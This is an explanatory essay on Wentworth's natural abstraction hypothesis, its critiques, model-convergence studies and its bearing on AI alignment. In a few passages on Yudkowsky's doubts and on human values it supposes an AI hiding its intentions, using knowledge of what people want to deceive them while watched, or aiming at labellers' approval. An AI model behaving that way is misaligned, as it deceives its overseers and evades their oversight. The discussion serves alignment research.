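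Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Pressure is a good summary of what we can measure, and a creature with different senses might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed: "Yup, that all sounds right." So people may agree about pressure partly because none of them can follow individual molecules.

But Wentworth thinks capable minds can overcome these limits. He imagines a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. Some goals in life are like this, and a mind pursuing them does better if it learns many abstractions and can pick up new ones when it needs them. Human eyes can't detect infrared light, for example, but people built thermal cameras and now reason about infrared. Wentworth claims that humans could pick up basically any natural abstraction if they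 had to.

Some evidence suggests that the senses matter less than one might think. A commenter in a later discussion gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak using her other senses. But Keller had a human brain and learned from people who could see and hear, so her case doesn't show how much the brain matters.

Wentworth's answer shows at most that a mind could form a concept, not that it will. The theorem about natural latents has the same limit. Soto expects an agent's starting point to have little effect but wants quantitative arguments. One could define a natural abstraction as a summary that is good for most observers on average, but Soto points out that this definition wouldn't help much if observers differed widely.

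### The pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they are alike. Harwood compares two learners that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first would form the concept "blue".

To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood invented a game played on a six-by-six board of squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps the player gets a score, and the board resets to a random pattern.

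Player A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. It could play perfectly with 36 rules, one for each square. If it has to keep its program short, it will do better to divide the board into "top half" and "bottom half" and use one rule for each. Player B is identical but gets points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the four-by-four middle. Harwood expects B to form the categories "rim" and "middle" and not to need the halves.

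The two sets of categories are unrelated. Each half of the board has eight middle squares and ten rim squares, so knowing which half a square is in gives us no information about whether it is in the middle or on the rim.

The game shows that goals can create categories, but it is a poor test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the starting colours are independent, no square carries information about another, so the board has no regularity for a natural latent to capture. One commenter similarly argued that the halves and the rim come from the players' goals, not the environment, and suggested putting both players on one board. A would then have to predict B's moves, and so would have a reason to learn about the rim and the middle.

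Harwood also discusses honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. People learned to understand the dances only after years of study, and Harwood thinks they succeeded only because they wanted to understand bees. If minds must have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they share concepts, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical minds think alike. Harwood offers to take any proposed natural abstraction and design a mind that lacks it.

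### What would count against the hypothesis?

Wentworth replied that the minds need to live in mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar senses, limits or goals. A mind with different senses just has to be more capable before it reaches the same concepts. Each mind does need a goal that rewards general-purpose ability, which the pixel game doesn't, and it must actually develop that ability.

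His reason is that minds have limited computing power. A mind can reason correctly without any abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but that could take an exponentially large amount of computing. It can also use a bad abstraction and make wrong predictions. Wentworth thinks that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient. A's list of 36 rules is a small example of correct reasoning without abstraction. It takes very little computing because the board is so small, but a mind that kept a separate rule for every molecule in a room would run out of memory.

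Wentworth also claims that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker minds use only part of the set, so a bee and a person can have different concepts without contradicting him. Harwood offers to design a mind that lacks some concept, but such a mind would refute the hypothesis only if it were also generally capable.

Wentworth said he would count the hypothesis as false if generally capable agents with different goals and limits lived in the same environment and still failed to converge on similar concepts. It would also count against the hypothesis if agents' concepts varied smoothly, with no preferred boundaries. People's disagreement over where cups end and bowls begin looks like a small example, though they could still share an idea of the typical cup and the typical bowl.

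The weak point is the word "capable". If we decide that an agent isn't capable enough whenever it fails to share our concepts, no result could count against Wentworth's claim. Before comparing concepts, researchers would have to measure general ability in some other way, such as by performance on unfamiliar tasks.

They would also need to measure how different two agents' goals are. Harwood reports that a colleague, Alex, suggested that small changes in goals might barely affect an agent's concepts, and that large changes in concepts might require exponentially different goals. Harwood thought this promising but knew of no work on it. Humans are too alike to be good subjects for such a test, but neural networks are less closely related to us.

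## Why does it matter for AI alignment?

To keep humans safe, an AI system needs some concept of a human. We can't define a human in terms of atoms, and most of what we care about, such as families and music, is just as hard to define. It would help a great deal if AI systems formed concepts of these things by themselves, and those concepts matched ours.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for neural networks, a network that learns to predict the world will contain concepts close to many human ones. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal calculations represent, could look for those concepts and use them to work out what the network is planning. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one mind's concepts translate into another's. If the hypothesis fails, researchers may have to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts at all,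 as Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth hopes researchers can go beyond reading a network's concepts and use one to set the AI's goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something we'd be happy for it to aim at, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI plans by general-purpose search, much as a satnav uses the same method to find a route to any address. Researchers would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

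The method would solve the inner alignment problem, which is that training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its designers chose. But the designers would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth thinks aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on one. He also expects researchers would have to express the target in the network's own concepts, since they probably wouldn't find it already there. They would have to reset the target repeatedly during training, or the system might become misaligned before they got to it.

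Some alignment researchers doubt that AI systems will contain a search process that anyone can redirect. Training might instead produce a mass of shortcuts that work only for the original goal. One critic doubted that we could easily redirect an adult human toward a new goal, even if we could read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth replies that a system without such a search process may not be very dangerous. That is true only if dangerous intelligence requires one, and nobody has shown that it does.

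*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) questions the other assumption. A network may well have a concept that corresponds to what we care about, but the concept could be very fuzzy. That might not matter much for prediction. A concept of health that fits nearly every real patient will predict hospital admissions well, even if it also includes permanently sedated people. But a powerful system trying to make everyone healthy might find that sedation is the easiest way to do it.

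### Yudkowsky's doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that an AI doesn't think in the concepts we use and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, interprets this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and works out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

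If human concepts didn't translate into the AI's concepts at all, the AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't accurately represent what our words mean. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fit its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fit that concept but needed fewer resources. Interpretability would yield only rough correlations. A clever AI would also realise that its goals and ours were bound to diverge, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent chance of doom is reasonable in such a world.

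He admits this is oversimplified. In a more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long, so researchers would need great precision to install it. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at 10 to 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours where they concern possible actions, and most where they depend on the AI's own workings. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort, but an AI that has no such thing as effort might instead classify problems by which of several methods work on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) both depend heavily on human internals in this way.

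One commenter replied that an AI has to model people's internals anyway to predict what they'll do. Treating humans as pursuing goals predicts their behaviour with little computation, so their values should appear in the AI's model as fairly explicit variables. The commenter was less confident, but still expected this to hold, for the values people would reach after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI could better predict people's clumsy attempts to say what they value if it also modelled what they were trying to say.

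This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have some concept of what we value. It's a weaker reason to expect a precise one, because most predictions about people need only a rough model of their values.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with the extreme version of Yudkowsky's view. An AI that couldn't translate any of our concepts couldn't learn from our science books, so it would have to rediscover physics by experiment. The problem doesn't apply to his more moderate view that an AI would understand electrons but misunderstand kindness.

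Yudkowsky suspected that his main disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI at the right concept, even if the AI has that concept. Yudkowsky doubts that it can. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, which is why he is interested in methods such as retargeting the search.

### Three claims about human values

People can easily confuse the claim that an AI will understand what they care about with the claim that it will care about the same things. A third claim, that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, lies between these two.

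Wentworth is most confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions. One summary of his work said he gave a probability of about 70 per cent that networks would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth corrected this, saying the 70 per cent was for both the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and the things humans care about being natural abstractions. He then raised his estimate to at least 85 per cent, apparently for the same combination.

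Wentworth is less sure that "human values" is a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* expresses a similar doubt. Two people can have the same concepts of liberty and safety but disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. An AI could learn both concepts from them without finding a single trade-off that counts as the human one. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values".

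Neither claim implies that an AI will act on the concepts it has. An AI could predict what a kind person would do without being kind, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The commenter who expected AI systems to represent human values saw no particular reason for the systems to share them. An accurate concept of what people want could even help a system deceive them, since the system would know how to behave while they were watching.

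Some researchers have hoped for "alignment by default", in which a network learns about human values by learning to predict the world, and further training on labelled examples then teaches it to use that knowledge. But the people who label the examples make mistakes, so their labels match what they will approve of better than what is good. The network may therefore learn to aim at approval.

### Do AI systems form the same concepts?

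Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But different training runs of BERT, a language model, generalise differently. In a study Chan wrote with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, small networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

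In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Yao and Feucht explain in *Universality* (2024) that the hypothesis is about which inputs a network treats as similar. Two networks can treat the same inputs as similar while using quite different internal numbers, so a match doesn't by itself identify any particular concept.

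In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in models of molecules, materials and proteins. They compared 59 models on five datasets, taking up to 50,000 structures from most of them. Some models take molecules as strings of text, and others take the positions of atoms in space. For each structure, they recorded the numbers in a model's last hidden layer, just before it produces its answer. Their main measure was, roughly, whether two models place the same structures close together.

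The text-based and position-based models agreed less than models of the same kind did, but more than the best pairs of vision and language models in the earlier work. Sequence-based and shape-based protein models agreed nearly twice as much as the best pairs of text-based and position-based models for small molecules. All the models needed a similar number of dimensions to describe a given dataset, about five for small, stable molecules and about ten for the more varied datasets.

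On familiar materials, the better a model predicted energy, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model. Small molecules showed a similar trend, except that a model called MACE-OFF predicted their energies well but represented them differently from the other good models. It does worse than one of those models on a broader test, so Edamadaka and colleagues think it has found a solution that works only locally. Even so, it shows that two models can both be accurate on a dataset and still represent it differently.

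### Shared data or a shared world?

Most of these systems learn from photographs, text and measurements that people chose to record, and many have similar designs. They might agree for those reasons alone, just as people might agree only because they have similar brains. More varied data wouldn't entirely answer this objection, since people also decide what satellites photograph and what medical scanners measure.

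The matter study gives the objection a good deal of support. On familiar materials, models with different designs and the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design and different data. On large molecules unlike anything in most models' training data, models with the same design instead resembled each other more. Nearly all the models made poor predictions about these molecules but represented them in nearly the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had lost much of the same information. This should make us cautious about treating agreement between AI systems as a sign that they have found real structure, because they can also agree because they miss the same things.

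The agreement between text-based and position-based models is better evidence for structure in the world, because these models had different training data, kinds of input and tasks. But the molecules in this comparison were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the text already contained most of the relevant information. Both kinds of input also list the atoms, so chemists had already divided matter into parts and the models didn't have to discover that division.

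The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests. Eleven of the 59 models are versions of one design and eight are versions of another, so the study amounts to far fewer than 59 independent tests.

We can also look at learners that didn't use human data. One of Chan and colleagues' examples of a network that discovered human concepts is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, though it had the same rules and aim as human players. Animals provide another comparison. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but only some species arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern.

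Shared human data doesn't easily explain these cases. But detecting lines is useful to almost any creature with eyes, so these cases are only weak evidence that different systems would share a concept as complex as "person". A better test would vary the training data and the network design separately, then compare the networks' concepts with each other's and with people's. The comparison with people matters because powerful AI systems might converge on concepts that no human uses. Wentworth himself makes an exception for systems large enough to use abstractions that don't fit in a human brain.

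### The critiques of early 2023

Two detailed critiques of Wentworth's research programme appeared in March 2023, four months before the crabs essay. They are about his mathematics and the claims he based on it, so people's agreement could still need an explanation.

Nate Soares had worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and shared Wentworth's hopes for it. His main complaint was that Wentworth's theorems didn't support what Wentworth said about them in English. For example, under the Telephone Theorem, information passed along a chain, like a message in the children's game, is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the limit of an infinitely long chain. Soares couldn't get any useful result for a finite chain, and he argued that the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window because the world contains only finitely many windows.

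Chan and colleagues made the same criticism. Most of the concepts we care about are useful only at limited distances. A gear's rotation speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but has no detectable effect in another galaxy.

Wentworth agreed that finite cases were essential and admitted they had turned out harder than he expected. His later work with Lorell addresses much of this criticism, since their theorem about natural latents covers finite cases.

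Chan and colleagues made another criticism that still applies, which is that information theory measures how much information something contains but not how hard it is to extract. An encrypted file contains everything in the original, but it's useless to someone who would need a billion years to decrypt it. Similarly, a theorem might guarantee that a human concept is a function of an AI's concepts even if nobody could feasibly calculate that function. Interpretability needs translations that researchers can carry out. Wentworth agreed completely and said he was working on the problem.

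They disagreed more about how to divide a system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room. We can work out which side from the position of either one, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, we can work out the side only from the midpoint, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into small neighbouring regions. One of the critics answered that physicists often use midpoints and distances, so it's hard to dismiss that description as unreasonable.

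The critics also noted that no theorem showed that many kinds of mind learn the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Wentworth basically agreed and admitted he had been overexcited when he called a related claim "basically proven". Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a huge number of natural abstractions, so the ones a mind noticed would depend on its design, training and goals.

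Chan and colleagues also worried that Wentworth had run no major tests of the hypothesis almost two years after announcing the project, even though he had called it mainly an empirical claim. He had tried some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said his experiments were meant to find the right answers quickly, not to convince other people. That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but it gives other people little reason to share his confidence.

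### The plan at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, Wentworth still wanted to understand abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the AI's search toward it. In *The Plan* (2025), his annual update, he describes natural latents as a major foothold but says he and Lorell are now looking for the next one. He still doesn't know which ways of representing information are natural, so the problem he conceded in 2023 remains open. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as a gas law, but they provide little information about how those variables are related.

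One reader objected to the choice of target for reasons like Byrnes's, saying that concepts such as love and humour may not be natural for an AI. How our values would change if we became wiser may also depend on how our minds work, so an AI that understood our present values could still extend them in a direction we'd reject.

Wentworth has so far mostly started from physical systems and asked which summaries suit them. The 2025 update also describes an approach that starts from minds, in which researchers would train networks with several designs on several sets of real-world images or video, then look for convergence in what the networks represent and how. This is close to the experiment needed to test the shared-data objection, but Wentworth says he understands this approach less well than the first.

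He expects it to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. A commenter replied that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas real training improves a network in small steps. Small steps will practically never find a solution with a thousand parts that is useless until all of them are in place, but training has a far better chance if each group of up to fifty parts helps a little by itself. So a network may never form a useful concept if no series of small improvements leads to it.
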